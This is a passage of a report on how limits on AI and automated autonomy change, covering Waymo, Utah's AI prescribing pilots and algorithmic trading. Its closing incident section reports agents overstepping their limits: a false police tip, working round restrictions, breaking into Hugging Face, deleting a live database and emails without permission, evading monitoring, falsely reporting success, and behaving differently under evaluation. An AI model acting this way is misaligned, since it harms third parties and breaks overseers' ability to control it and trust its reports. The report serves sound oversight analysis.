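Reliability ranks well ahead of explainability, and well ahead of security and privacy combined. These categories don't exactly match Liebhold's. A log of an agent's actions doesn't explain its reasons, and some developers who asked for limits on access may have been thinking of accidents rather than attackers. The answers also can't be assumed to hold for hospitals or banks, where errors are harder to spot and privacy law is stricter.

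None of these surveys ranks liability against the other reasons, but there are signs it matters. In a survey of 448 Microsoft developers by Choudhuri and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, respondents were willing to accept less autonomy from AI where they were responsible for the outcome. In Wu and colleagues' own survey, 46% worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs. In Vanson Bourne's survey of companies, 37% of respondents said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision.

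Cost, however, seems to push companies towards less supervision, since supervising agents uses up some of the money the agents save. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce, and half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Vanson Bourne found that 87% of respondents wanted faster authorisation of AI projects to stay competitive.

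Tighter controls may persuade companies to let agents act without prior approval. EY found that 6% of organisations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. Of these, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the rest. The figures for regulatory filings were 46% and 24%. The 6% is only about 105 organisations, and they may have built the controls because they were already keen on autonomy. But the developers also described controls as a way to give agents more autonomy. One wanted to fix exactly what an agent could access, change and delete "without having to supervise every action".

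## Case studies: driverless taxis, AI prescribing and automated trading

Surveys show what companies permit at one moment, but seeing whether limits loosen once a system has proved reliable requires following the same system for years. Waymo's driverless taxis and automated trading are among the few deployments with public records that long. Utah's experiments with AI prescribing began in January 2026, but the state publishes its contracts with the companies, so the reasons for each limit are unusually easy to find.

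### What a Waymo car decides alone

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. The software decides when to brake, when to change lanes and whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. Any of these decisions could kill someone, but nobody approves them first because a person working remotely couldn't review them in time.

Waymo limits where its cars drive themselves. Before opening a district, its engineers map the lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights in detail, and the car compares the map with what its cameras, radar and lasers detect. Passengers can't order a trip that leaves the mapped area. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes gradual expansion, with trials on a closed course and phased testing on public roads. In California, Waymo also needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)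 to run cars without drivers, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers.

When a car's software can't interpret a situation, such as a street half blocked by a removal van, it can send a question to a remote employee, who responds to requests rather than monitoring the car. The employee answers or suggests a path, but the software still drives and can reject the suggestion.

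Escalation works badly when many cars need confirmation at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but sometimes requested confirmation first. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and cars stood still in the road.

### Growth inside a boundary

Waymo opened its driverless service to the general public in 2020, in suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. The company reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. The number had passed half a million by November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

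Waymo only began taking the public on freeways in November 2025, and a year later it offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The five were the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

Waymo's operating domain expanded to include more cities and, in some of them, faster roads, as the provisional reading of the forecast predicts. But Waymo kept a boundary everywhere, so its cars can't take a passenger from Phoenix to the Grand Canyon, as a human taxi driver could for enough money.

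### How much safer the cars are

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reports.

Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at Waymo, set out the method in an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. They divide crashes by miles driven. Waymo's crash data come from reports the company must file with the federal regulator. The human rate comes from police records and mileage estimates for the same cities, weighted towards the places where Waymo drives most. A crash counts no matter who caused it, so the researchers don't have to judge fault.

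The human crash rate is the less reliable half of the comparison, because people don't report every crash to the police. Waymo's earlier analyses raised the human rate to account for a federal estimate that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If the new figure includes the same adjustment, removing it would reduce the 82% to about 74%, which is still a large difference.

Waymo's choice of comparison group matters more. The human average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars with poor brakes. A sober professional in a new car would do better than that average. The permanent reading of the forecast requires a comparison with people in the same job, which Waymo's figure doesn't provide.

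Waymo's own staff also did the analysis, though one check used data the company doesn't control. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, counted liability claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, they found 92% fewer injury claims than Swiss Re's records of human drivers would predict. There were only two such claims, so the exact percentage means little, but this result also favors Waymo.

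Data on deaths are still limited. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it kills people less often than American drivers do. Lijo uses the same rule for audits. Waymo's cars have now driven about that far, but some have been involved in fatal crashes, though other drivers caused the best-known ones. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that the mileage is too low to show whether such cars save lives.

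### The retreat of November 2026

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. Such recalls usually involve a software update, so the cars don't have to go back to a garage.

Even after the fix, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to Paoletto. On Highway 280, another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and "recurring incursions" into construction zones. The restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

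Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every market, although California's order did not apply in Arizona, Florida or Texas. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that the company had halted freeway rides in California over safety. On 20 November Waymo announced two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that one of the recalls still had no remedy ten days later.

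Waymo says nobody was hurt at the Highway 101 closure and its cars hit nothing. The incident therefore doesn't count toward the crash rate, and the 82% figure would be the same even if such incidents happened every week. A construction crew standing in a closed lane would still reasonably want to know about them. Most of the 270 million miles were also on city streets, so the average is weak evidence about freeways.

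The three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, as one would also expect of copies of one program. If a human taxi driver ignores a closure, the authorities can suspend that driver, but with Waymo they have to restrict the whole fleet, including thousands of cars that did nothing wrong that night. Part of the tighter treatment may therefore result from how the errors are distributed and have little to do with their number.

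Complexity, security and privacy, the forecast's three causes, had little to do with these events. The DMV acted because the cars had driven where they shouldn't, which is a reliability problem. Opacity may have contributed indirectly. If engineers could have read the reason for a wrong turn directly from the software, the June repair might have covered the November cases, but the public accounts of the recalls don't show whether it would have.

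Security problems have disrupted the taxis for short periods. Waymo suspended service in downtown Los Angeles in June 2025 after protesters set fire to several cars. In 2023, activists in San Francisco had found that they could immobilise a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. This was a simple adversarial attack, yet the service kept growing. The cars also film the streets all day, but the DMV didn't mention privacy in November.

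Money and law matter more for cars that people own. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a white paper on deployment, forecasts that only around 4% of new personal cars sold by 2035 will be capable of unsupervised (Level 4) driving. It attributes the slow spread of Level 3 cars, whose drivers must take over on request, to safety risks, liability and cost.

### Scoring Perrault's forecast

Perrault doubted that self-driving cars would operate at scale outside controlled conditions before AI was highly reliable. Waymo's half a million rides a week count as scale by most standards, though Lyft alone reported 828 million rides in 2024, or about 16 million a week. Waymo still operates in controlled conditions by this report's definition, because its cars face limits on place and road type that a licensed taxi driver doesn't. By that definition, the forecast has been right so far. Someone who took "controlled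 conditions" in 2022 to mean a campus or a fenced lane would call it wrong, since San Francisco has hills, fog, cyclists and double-parked vans.

The forecast was also fairly safe, so it deserves only modest credit. If Waymo's cars count as highly reliable, Perrault's condition has been met and the forecast no longer rules anything out. If they don't, it rules out only large fleets that run without special limits, and a regulator can add a limit quickly, as one did in November.

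Perrault's reason for his prediction is that AI trained on data handles symbolic information badly. Waymo's cars have failed to respond correctly to a closure sign and a police officer's raised hand, both explicit instructions that override the map and the usual rules of the road. These failures fit his explanation, although a system can misread an officer's hand for many other reasons. Waymo also reached half a million rides a week before researchers had settled whether he was right about symbolic information.

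### What Utah lets an AI prescribe

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can suspend particular rules for a limited time so that a company can try out an AI product, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) describes the purpose as testing AI "in a controlled environment". Both prescribing pilots are therefore managed settings by design, and the forecast depends on how that management changes.

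The first pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot answers medical questions. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the chatbot issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions that a licensed professional has written. The chatbot may not start or change a treatment.

A patient first proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose. It then checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Finally, the chatbot asks whether the drug is working, what side effects the patient has had and what else they take.

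The list of permitted drugs contains about 190 common medications for long-term conditions, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics, drugs that require regular blood tests, and controlled substances such as opioids.

*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes a chatbot that renews prescriptions without a doctor. The pilot is meant to reach that stage eventually, but in its first phase a doctor or other licensed practitioner authorises every request, so the chatbot makes no autonomous decisions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that the pilot was still in this phase after about three months, and the May policy memorandum still described doctors reviewing every renewal.

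### Nolla's three stages

The second pilot goes further because it covers new prescriptions. Since October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne treatments to people in Utah, for a fee that starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

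A doctor's role shrinks in stages. The table's last column uses Lijo's rule to show how much an error-free record would prove by the end of each stage.

| Stage | What the doctor does | Error rate ruled out by a spotless record |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Above about 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | Above about 0.6% |
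| From then on | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The system makes its first autonomous decisions after the hundredth patient. A later review can't prevent a bad prescription, but the doctor can still tell the patient to stop using the cream. Stopping undoes most of the harm for most acne treatments, but it might come too late for a heart drug.

Five hundred cases are enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the system makes a particular error once in 1,000 prescriptions, there is a 61% chance that it won't appear in the first 500. Under the review model, that risk would be acceptable for a mild rash, but far more evidence would be needed before a machine could prescribe a blood thinner. Utah seems to reason in roughly this way, since it let first prescriptions, the riskier kind of decision, begin with safer drugs.

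The thresholds Bruce reports are numbers of patients, which alone don't establish reliability. The stages therefore fit the provisional reading only if the state holds a company back when doctors find errors. The state can do this with Doctronic, because either side can end their agreement at any time and for any reason.

### Results so far

Little outcome data exists. After about three months, the state had received two monthly reports on Doctronic and no reports of serious safety incidents. Where the chatbot and the supervising clinicians disagreed, Doctronic judged the risk to be "minor-to-moderate" at most. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about convenience, 24-hour service and help in several languages.

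No serious incidents are known, but a practitioner authorised every prescription, so this is weak evidence about how safely the chatbot would prescribe on its own. Doctronic must also report how often its doctors agree with the chatbot. A high rate would not necessarily mean that the chatbot is accurate, because doctors who see its recommendation first may agree out of automation bias.

Doctronic's application to the state relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and the treatment plans were compatible in 99.2%. Experts who reviewed the mismatches judged the AI better in 36.1%. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study. It tested diagnosis, whereas the system in the pilot has to decide whether a patient should stay on an existing drug. Skill at diagnosis doesn't ensure that it will notice,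 for example, that a patient's kidney function has worsened since the last blood test.

### What doctors objected to

In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot to be "immediately suspended", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. The state refused, and its officials replied that doctors were still reviewing each renewal and that the state could change or cancel the programme if it missed its safety benchmarks, News From The States reports.

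The most serious medical objection is that the chatbot decides without the patient's full record. A dispensing record shows which drugs someone collected, but not falling kidney function, a new pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug. Utah's AI office answered in its May memorandum that people already often renew prescriptions with this little information. A pharmacist in the state can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval, and busy practices approve renewals in batches with little individual review.

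The office conceded that the comparison has limits, because a pharmacist at least speaks to the patient, and because missing information does the most harm in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. It also weighed the harm of doing nothing, citing an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed. The estimate doesn't show how many of these deaths quicker renewals would prevent, because people also stop taking drugs over cost or side effects.

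The memorandum then proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. It also proposed that patients on any of three drugs that prevent blood clots answer questions about bleeding before each refill, start with a 30-day supply and see a doctor after about 90 days. These were the first changes the office proposed after launch, and they tightened the pilot even though nobody had reported a serious injury. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had prompted the proposals by raising clinical concerns in public.

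### Liability and privacy in the contracts

The office also read Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals under the pilot.

By October the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had made this a condition from the start. Its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a contract with Nolla's parent company, forbids any user terms that limit liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. In the review model, this makes the operator bear more of the loss from errors, which gives it a reason to keep checking the output after the state stops requiring it.

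Security shaped some of the other limits. An outside team attacked Doctronic's system and found potential vulnerabilities. The state replied that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances whatever a user types, and that the guardrails make harm to typical users unlikely. Identity checks also prevent people from opening several accounts to collect extra refills. These measures only partly support the view that security concerns caused the limits, because the law also restricts human prescribers of opioids.

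The privacy terms in the contracts cover how the companies handle data. Neither company may sell its users' information, and Doctronic's agreement waives no privacy law. In its plan for health records, the office recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their full record or take a free video appointment, and note the reason if they refuse both, with "privacy preference" as one possible answer. Patients who refuse both can still get a renewal. The office therefore accepted that the chatbot would make some decisions with less information, rather than restrict it to patients who agree to one of the two options. This was partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular doctor whose records the chatbot could fetch.

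The memorandum contains little about explainability. The office and its critics argued about what information the chatbot has, which drugs it can handle and who is liable for its errors. A doctor could object on all of these points even if the chatbot explained its reasons perfectly.

### Why markets accepted opaque decisions

Stock markets gave machines more freedom much earlier. In 2022, one of Anderson and Rainie's anonymous respondents already doubted that people were in control, and gave Wall Street as the first example. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, noted that most estimates attributed half or more of share trading to high-frequency firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second.

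Most of those programs followed rules that people had written, so they weren't AI in today's sense. They are still a useful long-run comparison, because they made consequential decisions without prior approval and outsiders couldn't follow the logic, which firms deliberately kept secret.

Speed was one reason to accept this, as Cascio argued. A trading firm also knows by the end of the day whether its program made or lost money, and it can judge the program on thousands of such results without an explanation of its decisions. The firm usually bears the first loss itself, whereas a pedestrian bears the loss when a taxi fails to brake. Exchanges can also cancel trades made at absurd prices, but neither Waymo nor a pharmacist can undo a machine's decision in this way.

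### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within the hour. The SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

A fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, mostly to one another. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster as real buyers disappeared.

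An automatic check at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The pause was too short for any supervisor to understand the situation, but it helped by giving buyers time to return, so the limit worked without human judgement. In individual shares, meanwhile, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent or less. The exchanges cancelled these trades.

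Regulators responded with more limits of this kind. Within weeks, exchanges began to pause trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10% in five minutes. From 2013 they replaced these pauses with price bands, which prevent trades at prices too far from the recent average. In November 2010 the SEC also adopted the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to check every order against preset limits before it reaches an exchange, a form of prior approval given by software.

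The two agencies let trading programs continue trading autonomously and didn't require anyone to make them explainable. The agencies had needed almost five months to work out what happened, so in 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a shared record of all orders to speed up the next inquiry.

A trader may also have been attacking the programs that day. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, pleaded guilty in an American court to placing large orders that he meant to cancel. The orders gave a false picture of supply, and other traders' programs reacted to it. Economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. The authorities dealt with such attacks mainly by prosecuting the people responsible.

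### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The new order checks were soon tested when Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC described how the loss happened in a 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers because a technician missed one. On that server, a setting that the new software reused activated old code, which kept sending orders because it no longer registered that they had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made over four million trades in 154 stocks.

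Knight had staff who could have stopped the faulty trading. Before the market opened, its systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the staff guessed wrong about the cause and removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which spread the fault to those servers too.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. A simple cap that did block orders would have worked far better. The Market Access Rule had been in force for about a year when the trades happened. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule, and a competitor took over the firm in 2013.

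### Limits on the market instead of the machine

After 2010, regulators added limits to automated trading and dropped few of them. The limits were tested in March 2020, when falling share prices triggered 15-minute market-wide halts on four days as the pandemic spread. On the surface, this is the kind of lasting managed setting that Liebhold described.

Compared with human trading, however, much automated trading is not in a managed setting. Price bands, trading halts and the order checks of the Market Access Rule apply to a person's orders as well as a program's, and firms set loss limits for human traders too. Such automated trading has made consequential decisions for well over a decade. This is the strongest case so far against the permanent reading, although much of it involves simpler software than the AI Liebhold had in mind.

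Regulators changed the market itself by adding trading halts that apply to everyone, so they no longer had to decide which traders were machines. Banks might be able to do something similar with payments by holding every unusual transfer for an hour, no matter who ordered it. It is harder to imagine an equivalent for medicine, or for roads, where nobody can halt a city's traffic for five seconds whenever a car behaves oddly.

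### The deployments that disappeared

In the summer of 2023, a case study of driverless taxis might well have featured Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. That August, California let both Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, day and night. In October, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding part of the video of the incident. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

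Waymo's record looks like steady growth with a setback partly because Waymo survived. An average over every firm that has put driverless cars on the road would show more accidents and closures, and would make it seem less likely that operators overcome these limits with time. Knight's failure is known because it was too large to hide. Smaller failures tend to go unreported, which Neil Davies, another of Anderson and Rainie's respondents, named as a lasting problem of widespread autonomous systems, in which "mistakes get buried and failures aren't shared".

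All three fields also have a regulator that issues permits, investigates accidents and publishes what it finds. By contrast, a lender's software might wrongly refuse a few hundred people a year without ever causing a recall, a letter from a board or a loss that makes the news. These three cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they can't show how common such unnoticed autonomous decisions are, and they probably make AI decisions look more closely managed than they are elsewhere. They are better evidence of what changes the limits on autonomy. In all three, regulators let the machine act without first demanding an explanation of its reasoning, and the limits changed most often because of an error or a professional's fear of one.

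## Incident reports: agents that acted outside their limits

Most published accounts of agents breaking their limits come from the companies that build the agents, not from regulators, although some states have begun to require incident reports. These accounts help test the forecast by showing whether a managed setting contains an agent and what operators do when it doesn't. Under the provisional reading, operators would tighten the limits after a bad record.

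### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a tip about unsolved murders through a Philadelphia police website. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

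The company had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not banned submitting forms. Most office temps would understand that submitting an invented murder tip is destructive, so the rule relied on judgement that the model didn't show. Software that blocked every form would not have relied on the model's judgement, but it would have reduced the kinds of task the model could attempt.

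The tip was marked as spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic found the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The full delay was nearly 12 weeks, all but nine days of it before Anthropic found the incident. The company must have had a record of the session, since it later quoted the message, but nobody checked that record for ten weeks, so keeping it did not amount to monitoring.

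Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case and others, some of them on American government websites. In other cases, Claude ran commands on an outside server, reached data that required a fee or a credential, or got round limits on its web access. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than break-ins it had disclosed earlier. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement because the company did not name most of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

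According to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. OpenAI had found the same tendency when it tested how models react to a barrier. These incidents don't support Liebhold's security argument, which concerns attackers, because no hostile outsider caused them. They are failures of reliability, even though some of the results looked like hacking.

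Anthropic said it was changing its training and had notified every agency involved. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could be confident that it controlled its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, adds that Anthropic does not yet consider its safety training sufficient for searching the web and operating a computer. Those are two of the skills an office agent needs most.

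### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident". An OpenAI spokesperson said the company has since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

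California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which would make it a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

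No court has tested these claims yet, but the suit could affect how carefully companies confine their agents. A judgment against OpenAI would make it pay for more of the damage its agents do to other firms, which would give it more reason to prevent such damage. Any tighter limits that followed would be partly due to liability, which is not among Liebhold's three reasons.

### A deleted database

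Agents cause damage in ordinary use as well as in evaluations, which often give them difficult tasks with some safeguards switched off. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records of more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, incorrectly, that he couldn't restore the data.

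The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent was still technically able to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate the development database from the live one. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change code.

In September 2025, Replit released a new version of its agent, which it advertised as able to work for up to 200 minutes on its own. The company had restricted what the agent could damage while reducing how often a person needed to step in. This combination is sensible if the separation between test and live systems holds, because a mistake in a test copy does little harm.

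### Personal agents with no other operator

OpenClaw is a free agent that people run on their own computers. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it under another name in November 2025. Users connect it to a language model, give it access to their mail, calendars and files, and send it instructions through a messaging app. No employer or software company has to approve what it may do. A user who connects a mailbox and a web browser gives it all three abilities that Willison warns against combining.

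By the end of January 2026, more than 100,000 people had bookmarked OpenClaw on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Bookmarks measure interest better than use, but the rise was unusually fast. Security failures appeared just as quickly. The developers fixed a flaw that could have let an attacker take over an agent after its owner clicked one link. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found more than 21,000 copies that outsiders could reach, though not necessarily get into. Koi Security examined 2,857 add-ons in OpenClaw's public library and judged 341 of them malicious, about one in eight.

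In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked her agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It started deleting them without asking and continued until she reached the computer, despite messages she sent from her phone telling it to stop. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but Yue said her large inbox had forced the software to condense the conversation, which removed the instruction to wait. Her safeguard, like Lemkin's, was weak because it was only a sentence that the agent had to keep track of.

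Restrictions followed, mostly from people other than the owners. OpenClaw began scanning its add-ons for malicious code. Meta and several other companies told employees to keep OpenClaw off their work computers. In March, Chinese authorities warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including banks, against installing it, while a district of Shenzhen was proposing subsidies for businesses built on it. In April, Anthropic imposed a limit because of cost. Its flat-rate subscriptions stopped covering OpenClaw's use of Claude because such agents consumed too much computing power, but owners could still pay for what they used.

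Of these cases, OpenClaw comes closest to a deployment outside any managed setting. An owner can give it as much freedom as a human secretary, or more, and people kept using it after its failures became public. By the test set out at the start, that counts against the forecast, even if nobody would call the results successful. But nobody knows how many of its unapproved actions are consequential. Sorting newsletters, for example, is not, and some cautious owners limit the agent by running it on a separate computer with little to steal.

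Employers' stated reasons for banning OpenClaw fit the causal reading better than anything in the Anthropic or Replit cases. The employers worried about attackers and confidential data, which match security and privacy, two of Liebhold's three reasons. But the bans applied to office computers, and an employee could still run the same agent at home on a private mailbox. Security and privacy concerns therefore confined OpenClaw mainly where someone other than its owner stood to lose something and had the power to forbid it.

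### How often agents break their limits

Incident reports describe failures but seldom include the number of similar sessions that went well. Anthropic has published some of these numbers. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. The table lists these cases alongside two other counts.

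| Sessions examined | Problem counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 141,000 cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access | Unauthorised access to real systems, three cases | 1 in 47,000 |
| About 481 million sessions of many kinds | The same, four cases | 1 in 120 million |
| 43 runs by the UK AI Security Institute with internet access switched on | Actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people or organisations, nine runs | about 1 in 5 |
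| 8,600 ordinary sessions with coding agents | Severe evasion of monitoring, or severe overselling of success | about 1 in 50 for each |

The first two rates are based on largely the same incidents but differ by a factor of about 2,500. Most of the 481 million sessions gave the model no chance to do this kind of harm, since only 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look. Including the rest makes the rate much lower but doesn't reduce the risk. The first search also missed one incident, from January 2026, because it left out a set of sessions that turned out to have internet access.

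The institute's figure is high for reasons that don't apply to most customers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks disabled. A company that uses an agent to sort invoices shouldn't expect one run in five to go wrong in this way.

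Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six models behaved worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed its behaviour a great deal, for better or worse depending on whether the stated purpose was right. Incidents from evaluations may therefore exaggerate how often agents misbehave in real use. The study appeared on OpenAI's own research blog, and the company would benefit from that conclusion, so an outside replication would be valuable.

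However, agents also cause problems in ordinary use. The coding sessions in the table come from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce. In the severe cases, agents added changes to a project's main code without authorisation or falsely reported that a reviewing agent had approved their work. One deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported the conversion as complete. At a rate of two per cent, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day would have about 20 cases of each kind daily. False reports of success are especially awkward for an operator who relies on the agent's own account to decide which work to check.

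Another problem is that the public record depends on what companies disclose. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If companies disclose mainly what they expect to come out anyway, the public record will understate the number of failures. It will also make a company that searches hard for failures and publishes many of them look worse than one that does neither.

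Even a detailed report may leave the cause unclear. In Anthropic's four break-ins, an outside partner had built the evaluations, and a configuration mistake connected them to the open internet. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. A human security tester given the same false briefing might also have attacked a real company. Better training or a correctly configured network might have prevented these incidents, but four cases are too few to show which would prevent more in future.

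### What operators changed

None of the operators in these cases gave up on autonomous agents. They mostly narrowed what agents could access or added automatic ways to stop them, and some expanded autonomy elsewhere at the same time.

| Operator | What it tightened | What it continued or expanded |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No longer switches on internet access as standard in cybersecurity tests | Testing of AI models |
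| Anthropic | Blocks suspected escapes automatically, and suspended live internet access for internal evaluations | Auto mode as the default for many Claude Code users |
| OpenAI | Pauses a model automatically if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes | Always-on agents for customers |
| Replit | Separated development databases from live ones | A version of its agent that works alone for longer |
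| OpenClaw's developers | Scan add-ons for malicious code | Broad access to mail and files if the owner allows it |

Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's alerts and a similar tool at Anthropic, which also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company's tool blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That is far quicker than the ten weeks it took to find the Philadelphia tip. But the tool looks for attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access, so it might miss a false statement on a public form sent by a model that was allowed to be online. That may be why Anthropic took the cruder step of disconnecting its evaluations less than six weeks after Fortune's report.

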